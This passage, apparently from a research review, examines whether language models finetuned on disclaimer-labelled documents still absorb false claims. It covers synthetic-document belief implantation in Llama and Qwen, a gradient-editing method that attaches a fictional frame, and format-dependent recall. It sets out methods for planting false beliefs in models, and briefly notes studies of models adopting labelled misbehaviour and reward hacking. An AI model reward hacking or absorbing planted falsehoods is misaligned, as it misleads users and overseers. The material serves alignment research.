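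How models recall facts also depends on their architecture, which matters here because Penman's experiments used Qwen3-8B. *Moir* (2026) traced feed-forward layers in three model families and found recall most concentrated in Qwen3-8B, mainly in layers 8 to 17, which seems to support the storage account. However, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared feed-forward layers with attention across 17 models. GPT models matched the 2022 account, but in Qwen-based models early attention at the end of the subject's name contributed more than the feed-forward layers did.

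These results are compatible, because *Moir* compared feed-forward layers only with one another. In Qwen, corrupting the early attention layers barely reduced the effect, and Choe and colleagues confirmed those layers' role only by blocking attention's output across five consecutive layers. I would not read too much into the Qwen finding. A warning can reach the name only through attention, so a model that relies on attention there has a place where a gate could operate, but early attention may just be joining the pieces of a long name.

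### Facts learned in finetuning

The model learns Holloway's biography through finetuning, and facts learned this way may be stored in different places from those learned in pretraining. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) finetuned four models on invented films and their casts. They then ran each model with the finetuned weights at some tokens of a prompt and the original weights at the others. This shows where the finetuned weights have their effect without overwriting what the network has already computed.

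A hybrid with finetuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer came close to the fully finetuned model. A hybrid with finetuned weights everywhere except those two places almost never produced the right co-star. For some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. The results were similar whether the actors were real or invented, which makes them more relevant to Holloway. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, when Gemma was trained on Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films.

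Retrieval at the actor's name roughly matches what Meng and colleagues described. Retrieval at the last token differs because by then the hidden state can contain information from the whole prompt, including a warning or the wording of a question. In Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, *SCAN* (2026) also places about half of the components it links to a fact at the last token. Recall there could depend on context, which would fit the sensitivity to final words that Jang and colleagues observed.

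The last-token route was much stronger in Gemma and Llama 3 than in the older GPT-2 XL and Pythia, so findings mainly from GPT-2 XL may overstate how much newer models rely on the name alone. None of these experiments varied a frame, so they show only that the network has a place where a gate could act.

### How much of the warning reaches the key

The picture of keys and values allows a more exact statement of what storage requires. Suppose that the key at Holloway's name in a framed article is $k_s + k_f$, where $k_s$ comes from the name and $k_f$ is what the warning adds through attention. If the other weights stay fixed, training on the articles changes the matrix by

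$$\Delta W = g\,(k_s + k_f)^{\top}$$

where $g$ is a vector that pushes the output towards the biography. This form follows from the gradient for a weight matrix, which is always an error signal multiplied by the input. If $k_s$ and $k_f$ are at right angles, the strength of recall without the warning, as a share of its strength with the warning, is

$$r = \frac{\lVert k_s\rVert^2}{\lVert k_s\rVert^2 + \lVert k_f\rVert^2}$$

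When the name's part and the warning's part are equally long, $r$ is one half, as in the toy model with one subject weight and one frame weight. If the warning's part is a third as long as the name's, $r$ is 0.9 and the biography leaks almost completely. If it is three times as long, $r$ is 0.1. The storage account therefore depends on how little a warning changes the vector at the name, which a researcher could measure by comparing that vector with and without the warning.

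The change to the key may be small, since the name may occur hundreds of tokens after the warning, with other text competing for attention. But *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) provides evidence that preceding text matters. It tested edited facts after a short added passage. If the passage contained the subject, success fell by 6.1 per cent in Llama 3 and 13.3 per cent in Mistral. If it contained the old answer, success fell by about 40 per cent in both. The larger drop may come from the direct reminder of the old answer rather than from any change to the key.

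Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, prove a result that resembles the case of equal lengths. They consider one gradient step on one text, in a simplified transformer whose attention falls almost entirely on two tokens, one relevant to the answer and one incidental. After the step, the model gives the new answer when both tokens are present, but without the incidental token it gives an older answer associated with the relevant one.

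This is a mechanism for context-gated recall, and it uses the same kind of gradient as the storage account. Whether a weakened link is recalled depends on the strength of competing associations. Ed Sheeran's name already has strong associations with music, so a weakened link to sprinting might not be recalled. Holloway's name has almost no strong associations, so a half-strength link could be enough to produce his opening hours.

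### What feed-forward layers learn first

The calculation assumes a given key and doesn't show whether training will make attention carry the warning into it. Chen and colleagues provide the best argument that it may not. In their trigger task, the fixed token, which they call noise, appeared half the time, and a model could predict it from a learned association. The rest of the time, the model had to look up the target earlier in the sequence.

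The trained model gave the noise token about half the probability, as it should. When the researchers removed the second feed-forward layer, the model predicted the target with a probability of about 0.98. The tendency to predict the noise token was stored in that layer, while attention had learned to look up the target.

Their first theorem explains why the feed-forward layer learns to predict the noise before attention does: it receives the stronger early gradient described in the previous section. Their second shows that once the feed-forward layer predicts the noise, a gradient step makes attention put more weight on positions just after a trigger, and more on those that hold the target than on those that hold noise. Attention therefore specialises in what the feed-forward layer cannot predict.

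A third theorem covers a simplified memory with no feed-forward layer. A single matrix learns both the noise and the correct answers, but stores the noise in a small separate component. After enough training, removing that component makes the predictions almost entirely correct. A model can therefore store noise separately from correct answers without two kinds of layer, although feed-forward layers learn the noise when they are present.

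For Holloway, the name would correspond to the trigger and the biography to the noise token. This suggests that a feed-forward layer would hold the direct link that, on the earlier argument, removes the pressure to build a gate. Attention would then have no target left to look up.

I find this plausible, but results from a two-layer network cannot establish it for a large one. The theorem about the first gradient step assumes that all the trainable weights start at zero. Qwen3-8B starts finetuning with attention that already lets it act on a warning, so the feed-forward layers may have a much smaller head start. In a deep network, the vector that enters a middle feed-forward layer also contains information from earlier text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their simple associations could extend to such vectors, in which case a feed-forward layer could itself learn a gate.

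Their tests on a real model complicate the analogy further. They discarded the smaller components of some feed-forward matrices in Pythia-1B, then prompted the model with "Madrid is located in". The probability of "the" fell from 0.50 to 0.03, and that of "Spain" rose from 0.08 to 0.30. The discarded components had supported a grammatical habit at the expense of the fact. This does not contradict the tracing results, since the fact could be in other layers or in the components that remained. But it shows that removing feed-forward components is not the same as removing facts, and that the habit in the artificial task may be a poor stand-in for a biography.

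### Whether a record of origin survives

A model might discount a claim even if the name always brings up the biography, provided that some sign of the claim's origin comes up too. Training may leave a record of that origin in the network, and a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states, may be able to read it. Neither would be evidence that the model uses the record when it answers.

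Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, studied one kind of origin, the order in which a model learned its facts. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias, so the model couldn't use what it had learned about them in pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another. Then they asked about each alias using questions of a form absent from the training data, such as "What does this alias mean?", and recorded the model's hidden states.

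The average hidden states of the six groups lay roughly along a line, in the order the model was trained on them. A linear probe distinguished people in the first group from people in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers tested the probe on people it had not been trained on, so it had not just memorised names. When they instead mixed all six groups from the start of finetuning, the probe did no better than chance.

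More surprisingly, the record persisted after the conditions that created it had ended. The probe still reached about 63 per cent after 30 further passes through all the data in mixed order. The record also appeared in Qwen2.5 models and in an eight-billion-weight Llama model finetuned with low-rank adapters.

It is less clear what the probe detects. Training again on an early group moved that group toward the recent end of the line, and so did training longer on a group. The direction that separates familiar names from unseen ones also puts the six groups in order. The probe may therefore be detecting degrees of familiarity. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that most of the signal remained after they controlled for 13 statistics of the activations and outputs, including several related to confidence, and they do not claim to have found its cause.

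The record was much weaker for individual training examples. When every person appeared in both of two stages but with different questions, probes identified the stage of a particular question only about 60 per cent of the time, and mixed training removed even that signal. A warning on one false story about Ed Sheeran would depend on this weaker kind of record because it applies only to that story, whereas a warning that covers everything the model reads about Holloway might be recorded with his name.

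The researchers also finetuned a model to say which of two training stages an alias came from, and it answered correctly for 79.8 per cent of aliases not used in the finetuning. The network can therefore use the signal that marks the training stage. But the model was finetuned on that very question, and the researchers say they cannot claim that models use the signal in ordinary answers. To show that, someone would have to alter the signal inside the network and see whether the answer changed, much as causal tracing does for facts.

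Information about when a model learned something is also different from information about whether the source was reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite earlier work that found linear encodings of reliability cues in some settings, which are closer to what a frame would have to leave in the network. They suggest that training order stays encoded because gradient descent puts little pressure on a model to remove a distinction that does not interfere with the loss. The same reasoning applies to reliability, but it also implies that there is little pressure on the model to use either distinction when a patient asks about opening hours.

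## Finetuning experiments with labelled documents

A network's record of where a claim came from is of little use to a patient unless it changes the network's answer. The most direct test is to finetune a model on labelled documents and then ask it about the claim without the label. Slocum and colleagues did this as part of a larger study of implanted beliefs, and Penman did it to get a baseline for a new training method. In both studies, the label made little difference to the model's answers about most claims.

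### Implanting the claims

Slocum and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They chose 24 false facts and sorted them into four classes by how plausible the model was likely to find them. Nine were egregious, such as the inverse cube law of gravity and the cakes baked at 450 °F. Five were subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane. Five concerned events shortly before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends, such as the claim that Kansas voters approved an abortion amendment they had in fact rejected. The last five concerned events after the cutoff, so the model's training text contained nothing that contradicted them.

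For each claim, the researchers prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. Language models then used the description to propose types of document, write the documents and revise them. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the standard set of 40,000 contained around 20 million tokens about a single claim. The researchers added 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained a rank-64 adapter, usually implanting one claim per model.

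They compared this with a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, and with AlphaEdit, a later relative of the ROME editing method. For the system prompt, they used the most convincing of 20 candidates.

### How deep the beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply a model believed a claim by checking whether it applied the claim to related tasks, whether it kept the claim under pressure, and whether its hidden states represented the claim as they represent true statements.

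The finetuned models did well at applying their claims to related tasks, except for some egregious claims. One model had learned from its documents that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios, a discovery the documents credited to an invented Dr Elena Marconi. When a user asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, the model recommended psychology courses and cited Marconi's research. Prompted models also applied their claims widely, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

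The researchers told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered belief in the false claim only slightly in the finetuned models but substantially in the prompted ones. In debates, finetuned models often defended the claim with details from the documents. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, held its implanted beliefs about equally well whether it reasoned for a few tokens or around 1,200. It changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

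The instruction about false finetuning is similar to a disclaimer given only after training, when the user asks the question. A developer therefore can't count on a general warning at that point to make up for the model's failure to discount content during training.

For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe to separate ordinary true statements from ordinary false ones. It classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, although egregious claims were again an exception. For a stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on both kinds, together with facts they had not implanted, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. These probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before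 it.

The stricter probes may have detected something other than falsehood. They relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and on others that respond to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text did, so a probe could have detected their style.

On this evidence, finetuning usually produced belief in this report's sense. The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues describe the method as a partial success.

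### What the documents needed

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, models accepted most of the subtle claims and the claims about events before the cutoff when asked directly. Belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

Claims also tended to take hold better if the model gave them a higher probability before finetuning. The researchers measured this prior probability using the model's probabilities for the true and false options in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, it explained about 60 per cent of the variation in how well the claims took hold. This agrees with the toy model, in which a claim with a lower prior probability ended up less probable without the frame. But these documents carried no frame, so the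 result supports only what the toy model showed about prior probability.

To study diversity, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many distinct prompts they used to generate them. At the lowest setting, they only paraphrased the description of the false world. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but were much less likely to use the claim in indirect tasks.

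Diversity may help for the same reason that Meng and colleagues averaged a subject's key over random prefixes before editing a fact. If the surrounding text varies, training cannot tie the claim to any one version of it. But a disclaimer at the top of every document stays constant, so it should remain part of the context that triggers the claim. Diversity alone therefore does not explain why a model would recall the claim when the disclaimer is absent.

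The apparent credibility of the source had little effect on belief. Slocum and colleagues had a language model rewrite the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented but believable ones, or none, and belief was about the same in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with the description of the false world and stated the claim clearly.

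An ideal predictor that worked out who was writing should have given more weight to better sources. No such effect appeared here, which is evidence against the idea that finetuning weighs sources that way, at least without special training on what a reliability tag means. But the test may not have been very sensitive. If 10,000 documents are enough to make a model believe a plausible claim, 40,000 may produce belief even when the model gives each one much less weight. A test with 3,000 documents would have been more likely to show an effect of credibility.

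### Disclaimers on every document

Slocum and colleagues then placed a disclaimer at the top of every document. A short version said that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. A more conspicuous one called it a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The longest summarised the false world and identified which parts were false. The disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in more plausible ones. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained on conversations with the disclaimer in the user's message or the assistant's reply.

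In the toy model, a plausible claim starts with a higher prior probability than an egregious one, so training has to raise it only slightly. This is one possible explanation for the difference between the two kinds of claim.

The large number of documents may also explain why disclaimers appeared to fail. Suppose a disclaimer removed three quarters of each document's effect, and the effects simply added up. Then 40,000 labelled documents would have as much effect as 10,000 unlabelled ones, which is enough to teach the model most plausible claims but not all the egregious ones. Disclaimers would appear to fail on plausible claims even though the model had discounted every document heavily. The experiment can't rule this out, because the researchers report the disclaimer results only for large document sets. Repeating it with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents would be a fairly easy way to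 find out.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about synthetic document finetuning before implanting a claim as usual, but this did not reduce the model's belief in the claim. Before finetuning, the Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, yet finetuning on them still changed its answers. Finetuned models rated the documents about their own false claim as more realistic than the original model had, and in some cases as more realistic than web text, apparently because they had learned the claim.

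One intervention did prevent belief. Slocum and colleagues trained on conversations that began with a system prompt containing the false description, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model did not hold the false beliefs, even the plausible ones. When they put the same instruction at the top of documents instead of conversations, it prevented belief in egregious claims but only weakened belief in the others.

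The researchers suggest that the instruction directed the training into a part of the model that handles role-play and left its ordinary truthful behaviour alone. The work on inoculation prompting suggests a simpler explanation. A model told to pretend can already produce most of the false answers, so the training has little left to teach it. The two explanations could both be right, but they make different predictions. If predictability matters, the protection should depend on how probable the instruction made the training answers before training. An instruction to pretend should protect the model even without revealing the claim if role-play matters in itself.

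The longest disclaimer complicates the inoculation account. It also summarised the false claims, which should have made them easier to predict, but it did not stop the model from learning the plausible ones. This result counts against the earlier prediction that a warning should work better if it spells out the claim than if it is general. The evidence is not decisive, because nobody measured how much the summary raised the probability of the documents' text.

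### A tag that gated the topic but not the belief

In their standard method, Slocum and colleagues put the string "DOCTAG" before every synthetic document and left the tag itself out of the loss. They added the tag to solve a salience problem: without it, finetuned models brought up the implanted subject where it did not belong. For example, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in health policy.

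Adding web pages reduced this habit, and adding the masked tag reduced it further. The researchers explain that the model learns to bring up the subject only when it sees the tag. But the tag did not strongly affect belief. When a user asked directly about the drug without any tag, the model still gave the false account.

So the tag confined the model's tendency to bring up Relyvrio to tagged documents, but it didn't confine the claims about the drug. The argument from the training objective explains this difference rather well. A model that drifts towards Relyvrio in every context predicts ordinary web pages badly, so it can lower its loss by confining that tendency to tagged documents. But hardly any of the web pages would have contradicted the claims about the drug, so confining the claims didn't lower the loss. The experiments support this explanation, since the unwanted mentions increased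 when Slocum and colleagues kept the tag but removed the web pages.

Including the tag in the loss lowered belief on some tests, which does not fit the argument. Training a model to predict a tag should only teach it to write tags, and nothing in the argument implies that this would weaken the model's belief in the claims that follow.

### Labels before and after the text

Penman compared unlabelled documents with documents labelled at both ends, using the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Two of the four tests, on Ed Sheeran's Olympic victory and on Holloway, used about 10,000 documents each, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text, and ran for 656 steps. The other two used 24 invented novelists and 50 invented entities from various fields. For each novelist or entity, Penman finetuned a fresh adapter for 20 steps on a short paragraph and five paraphrases of it.

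The study's main measure is the resisted score, the share of answers that are coherent and treat the planted content as false. An answer that also gives the content's source still counts. In the long runs, Penman asked the model five questions every five steps and averaged the results from step 600 onwards. In the short runs, the score is an average over all the subjects.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed entities |
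|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled documents | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Labelled documents | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Gradient editing, fictional frame | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gradient editing, planted-test frame | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| In-context distillation | 0.95 | 1.00 | not run | not run |

Labels changed nothing for Sheeran or the novelists and helped slightly with the mixed entities. For the dentist, the score was lower with labels than without. This is weak evidence that labels did harm, because the score without labels varied widely with the order of the documents (95 per cent interval about 0.10 to 0.50).

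After finetuning on the unlabelled dentist documents, the model treated Holloway as unreal in 30 per cent of its answers, even though nothing in the documents suggested that he was fictional. Perhaps it sometimes failed to recognise the name and denied that he existed. A resisted answer is therefore not always a sign that the model has learned the claim and discounted it, and small differences between low scores mean little. The very high scores lower in the table are harder to explain in this way.

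The snapshots also make it unlikely that Qwen3-8B applied a large partial discount to each labelled document. Penman reports that models trained on labelled documents and models trained on unlabelled ones both started near the untrained model's neutral handling and drifted towards belief, and that the labels did little to slow the drift. If labels had removed three quarters of each document's effect, the models trained on labelled documents should have lagged well behind. This evidence does not settle the matter for the larger Llama model.

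The studies also seem to disagree about implausible claims. Disclaimers reduced belief in egregious claims in Llama 3.3 70B, but labels did not reduce belief in the Sheeran story in Qwen3-8B. The larger model may have had firmer knowledge for the disclaimers to reinforce. But the training and scoring also differed, and nobody has finetuned both models on the same labelled documents.

Penman took the labelling method and the two long scenarios from Mayne and colleagues. Penman, whose account of their work this paragraph relies on, reports that they established Negation Neglect as a robust effect and found that it extends from facts to behaviour. Models trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the misbehaviour almost as often as models trained on the same examples without labels.

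### Editing the gradient

If labels in the text have so little influence on what a model learns, a trainer could try supplying the frame another way. Penman's Goggles method changes the gradient during finetuning and leaves the documents unlabelled. Each layer component that has an adapter also gets a small network called an editor. A training step on a planted document works as follows.

1. The model predicts the document's tokens, and the training program computes the ordinary gradient of the next-token loss.
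2. For every token, the editor receives the activations entering the adapter, the gradient arriving at its output, and the adapter's own current output. These describe what the text contains, what the step is about to teach and what the adapter has already learned.
3. The editor computes a correction for each token and averages the corrections over the document.
4. The program adds the average to the ordinary gradient and updates the adapter.

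In symbols, step $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \mathrm{Adam}(\phi_{k-1},\; g_k + \hat r_k)$$

where $\phi$ is the adapter's weights, $g_k$ the ordinary gradient, $\hat r_k$ the correction, and Adam a standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes. The editors operate only during training. Afterwards the adapter is an ordinary one, and a user can question the model without them.

The editors must first learn which corrections produce the frame. Penman generated about 40,000 documents on about 4,000 subjects, with roughly ten questions per subject, and added four more scenarios from Mayne and colleagues. The teacher was the untrained Qwen3-8B, which had the source paragraph and the frame in its prompt. It answered the questions as it had for the polymer Crysolene-7, giving the facts and calling them fictional.

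An inner training loop then finetuned adapters on the unlabelled documents with the editors attached. An outer loop compared the resulting model's answers, given without any frame in the prompt, with the teacher's, and adjusted the editors to bring them closer. The outer loss was

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \sum_s \left[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{locality}}(\phi_s)\right]$$

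Here $\psi$ is the editors' weights, and the sum runs over several points $s$ in the inner training. The first term measures how far the answers about planted claims diverge from the teacher's. The second measures the same divergence on unrelated questions, to keep the editors from making the model call everything fictional. Penman weighted the two equally, with $\lambda = 1$. Training one set of editors took about 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

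Penman then froze the editors and used them on subjects they had not seen. The table shows the results. Penman's overall figure of about 91 per cent appears to average over both frames, since the four scores for the fictional frame alone average 88 per cent. The other frame said that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents to test whether models absorb false claims. Under that frame, the model mentioned the source in 79 per cent of its resisting answers about the dentist and never on neutral questions, so it could recall fairly specific information about a claim's source and use it selectively. Scores on two general benchmarks, TruthfulQA and GPQA, stayed within measurement error of the untrained model's.

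The editors don't use labels or check whether a document is true. They would presumably attach the fictional frame to an accurate biography just as they do to Holloway's, so the trainer has to choose which documents to run through them. Their success therefore doesn't show that a model can learn to heed a disclaimer in its training text.

### What ordinary training fails to find

The results show that a model can hold a claim together with its frame. The adapters had rank 16 in every run, whether or not Penman used the editors, so ordinary finetuning can't have failed because the adapter had too little capacity.

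In-context distillation, Penman's main comparison, reached the same result with an ordinary gradient. It trains on the documents and on the teacher's answers at the same time, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{documents}} + \beta\,D_{\text{answers}}$$

where $D_{\text{answers}}$ is the divergence between the model's unframed answers and the framed teacher's, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Values of 0.5, 1 and 2 worked about equally well. The drawback is that each new subject needs its own questions and teacher answers, which is why Penman did not run the method on the 74 short subjects.

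This result closely fits the argument from the training objective. The distillation term constrains how the model answers a plain question, which labelled documents alone do not do, and the model then discounts the claim. However, training a model on good answers would probably improve its answers whichever account of storage is correct. The experiment identifies a missing constraint but provides little evidence about how the weights held the claim without it.

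It would also help to know whether the discounting solutions predict the planted documents as well as the believing ones do. The argument depends on both being able to reach the same next-token loss, but Penman's main results include only resisted scores and benchmark scores. If discounting made the documents harder to predict, ordinary training would penalize it, leaving less to be explained by inductive bias.

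Penman found that the editors produced unusually large adapter updates. Their spectral norm, the most that an update can stretch an input, averaged 43, compared with 3.5 after ordinary finetuning on the same data. But when Penman capped the norm at 3.35 after every step, the model still scored 0.98 on Sheeran and 0.78 on the dentist. A discounting solution of ordinary size therefore exists, which is evidence against the idea that ordinary training never finds one because it lies too far away. This also weakens the earlier suggestion that weight decay disfavours such solutions because they need larger weights, at least when the model learns that the claim is fictional instead of hiding it behind a gate.

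The evidence that the frame lasts is less complete. Penman reports that it persists under further finetuning that pushes the model back towards the claim. In the long runs, the planted documents asserted the claim for 656 steps, more than twice the longest run in the editors' own training, and the resisted score stayed high. But the editors remained attached to the planted documents throughout, and only the ordinary text produced unedited gradients. Penman describes no run in which training on the planted documents continued after the editors were removed, so we know that the editors can keep a model discounting a claim, but not how long it would continue without them.

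Such persistence also required special preparation. When Penman trained editors only on runs of 20 steps, the model's resistance to the Sheeran story fell during the long training run, ending at 0.32. Its TruthfulQA score dropped from about 0.70 to 0.12, so the training also badly damaged the model.

### The share of tokens and the wording of the label

Penman did not test whether models neglect the frame because it has so few tokens, and the limited evidence does not favour that explanation. Penman's sample warning is 66 words long. If the closing warning was about as long, and the documents resembled the 500-token ones that Slocum and colleagues used, the two warnings made up around a quarter of the text. The short runs used single paragraphs, so labels of that length would have been an even larger share. Those runs produced scores of 0.01 and 0.12.

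The longest disclaimer in the Llama experiments did no better than the short one on plausible claims, but the disclaimers also differed in content. A proper test of length would keep the warning's meaning fixed, vary its length from a sentence to several paragraphs, and use documents of the same length throughout.

The wording of a label might matter more than its length. Training data contains many texts that name a novelist and few that begin by declaring all their contents untrue, so a model might respond better to the more familiar label. In one small finetuning experiment described on an online forum, naming a known fiction author or quoting an expert who rejected the claim reduced the model's belief more than a flat denial did. The experimenter later conceded that the result came largely from differences in phrasing and from the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim. The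 experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that familiar labels work better. Testing that idea would require many claims and matched wording.

### Limits of the designs

The most important limitation is that the training data included no unlabelled documents contradicting the claims, which are the documents that would make a gate worthwhile. Thousands of documents asserted one claim and were mixed with unrelated text, so claims such as Sheeran's victory conflicted only with what the model had already learned. The experiments therefore tested the situation in which the argument predicts failure, and they found it. They did not test whether contradictory documents would cause the model to discount the claims. That test would better distinguish this explanation from a general inability to learn from labels.

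The amount of repetition is also unusual. A novel or a retracted article may appear only a few times in pretraining, among millions of texts on other subjects, whereas these models were trained on 10,000 or 40,000 documents about a single claim. Llama 3.3 70B usually didn't come to believe a claim from fewer than 2,000 documents, even unlabelled ones. Results from such concentrated training may exaggerate how much a model would believe after one labelled story. Sutradhar and Roger trained on many claims together, but they put a facts tag before each document and wanted the model to believe each tagged fact.

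Both studies trained adapters on models that had already learned to act as assistants. In full pretraining, by contrast, every weight can change, and the model learns what disclaimers mean at the same time as it learns facts. Adapters are also sensitive to settings. Penman warns that the frame does not take hold if the learning rate is lower than the one used to train the editors. The frame did take hold in the long runs, which used a tenth of that rate. Perhaps more steps can compensate, but the study does not explain the difference.

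Language models judged nearly all the answers. Slocum and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet. For the long runs, Penman used GPT-5.5 with a separate rubric for each question, because a generic prompt missed answers that accepted a claim indirectly. For the short runs, Penman used the untrained Qwen3-8B, which may be worse at noticing such answers. Some of Penman's numbers also differ between the main text and the appendices. For example, the distillation score for Sheeran is 0.95 in one place and 0.90 in another. Differences of that size are too small to affect the contrast between roughly 0.1 and 0.9, but they are a reason not to rank the methods that worked.

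Finally, the evidence about labels comes from very few base models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) puts the method to a new use, but it also finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, with the document pipeline of Slocum and colleagues. Its roughly 56,000 documents presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to earn a high score) as compatible with good behaviour. They were meant to stop a model that learned to reward hack from developing broader misbehaviour, but according to the paper's title they did not. So even where finetuning implants a belief that passes tests of depth, the belief may not determine what the model learns next.

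Neither study of labelled documents reports asking the same questions with the training label put back. The results therefore show that models recall labelled claims when the label is absent, but not whether recall depends partly on the label.

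## Experiments in which recall depends on context

Several groups have tested models with and without the context that was present in training. The contexts were text formats, tags and system prompts, but not disclaimers. In some experiments the context made a large difference, which is the best evidence against context-independent storage.

### Random sequences in two formats

Zhou and Zhang trained a transformer with 162 million weights from scratch on roughly equal amounts of English Wikipedia and TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. For each format, they made 32 random sequences of 8 to 512 tokens, using eight tokens that appeared nowhere else in the data. They then cut the text into blocks of 1,024 tokens and pasted each sequence over a random stretch of text in each of 8,192 blocks of its own format. During training, each sequence therefore appeared only in Wikipedia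 text or only in stories.

To test recall, they added the first few tokens of a sequence, just enough to tell it apart from the other 63, to the end of new text in one format. They then measured the average log-probability per token that the model gave to the rest of the sequence, where zero would mean certainty.

Recall was much worse in the other format. For the standard run of two passes through the data, Zhou and Zhang show the drop only in a graph, but they give exact values for a run of 16 passes. The table compares these values with the results of the two remedies they tried.

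| Training method | Stories in stories | Wikipedia in Wikipedia | Wikipedia in stories | Stories in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 16 passes | −1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | −1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.0048 | −0.015 |
| Rewriting, four to one | −1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | −1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | −0.00078 | −0.0022 |
| Rewriting, one to one | −4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | −5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | −0.000068 | −0.00030 |
| CASCADE, one model | −3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | −3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | −3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | −5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
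| CASCADE, eight models | −9.7 × 10⁻⁹ | −8.5 × 10⁻⁹ | −2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | −9.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

If these are natural logarithms, the ordinary model gave each token a probability of about 99.5 per cent for Wikipedia sequences in stories and 98.5 per cent for story sequences in Wikipedia. A model spreading its probability evenly over the eight possible tokens would give each 12.5 per cent, so most of the learning had carried over. But at those rates, the ordinary model would reproduce a whole sequence of average length, 260 tokens, only about 29 per cent of the time for Wikipedia sequences in stories and 2 per cent for story sequences in Wikipedia, compared with almost always in the home format.

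Neither pure context-independent storage nor pure context-gated recall fits the results. Measured in logits, about 0.3 to 0.56 of what the model had learned carried over to the other format, depending on whether the baseline is a guess among eight tokens or among the whole vocabulary. The toy model, with its shared weights, gave one third and one half. The agreement is only rough, because a few badly predicted tokens can dominate an average log-probability.

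A small change in training made recall depend much more on the format. When Zhou and Zhang used overlapping blocks and computed the loss only on the second half of each, probabilities in the other format fell to about 77 and 65 per cent per token. They attribute this to the loss of local connections. Every token the model learned to predict then had at least 512 tokens of context before it, so the model had little chance to learn a sequence without the surrounding format.

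### What the training data rewarded

Once the opening tokens have identified a sequence, nothing in the data penalises a model for completing it in either format, because no Wikipedia sequence ever appears in a story with a different continuation. Gated and ungated solutions fit the rest of the sequence equally well. Training still produced a partly gated one, so the optimizer's inductive bias evidently doesn't always favour ungated storage.

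The opening tokens are an exception. Suppose a story sequence and a Wikipedia sequence share their first two tokens and then diverge. Inside a story, the data always continue with the story sequence, so a model that tracks the format predicts the third token better. Knowing the format cuts the candidates from 64 to 32, which saves $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) nats each time a sequence appears. That is roughly twice the saving per document in the earlier example of 900 framed and 100 unframed documents. Training therefore rewarded a link between format and sequence over the first few tokens, and the link may have spread to the later tokens. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss would show whether it did.

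### Two ways to loosen the link

Zhou and Zhang first tried rewriting the data. They copied half of each format's sequences into the other format and tested cross-format recall on the remaining half. They judged that useful results required at least 2,048 copies in the other format for every 8,192 in the original format, or one for every four. Even with equal numbers of copies, log-probabilities were more than ten times worse in the other format than in the original. They conclude that rewriting real data on this scale would cost too much.

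More importantly for framed documents, rewriting some sequences in another format also helped the model recall the other sequences outside their home format, where it had never seen them. At least part of the dependence on format must therefore have come from a general tendency to tie sequences to formats. Many facts appear in several formats in ordinary pretraining, so a pretrained model may have lost much of this tendency before anyone finetunes it on Holloway. That would help explain why finetuned models recall labelled claims so readily, but Zhou and Zhang worked only with models trained from scratch.

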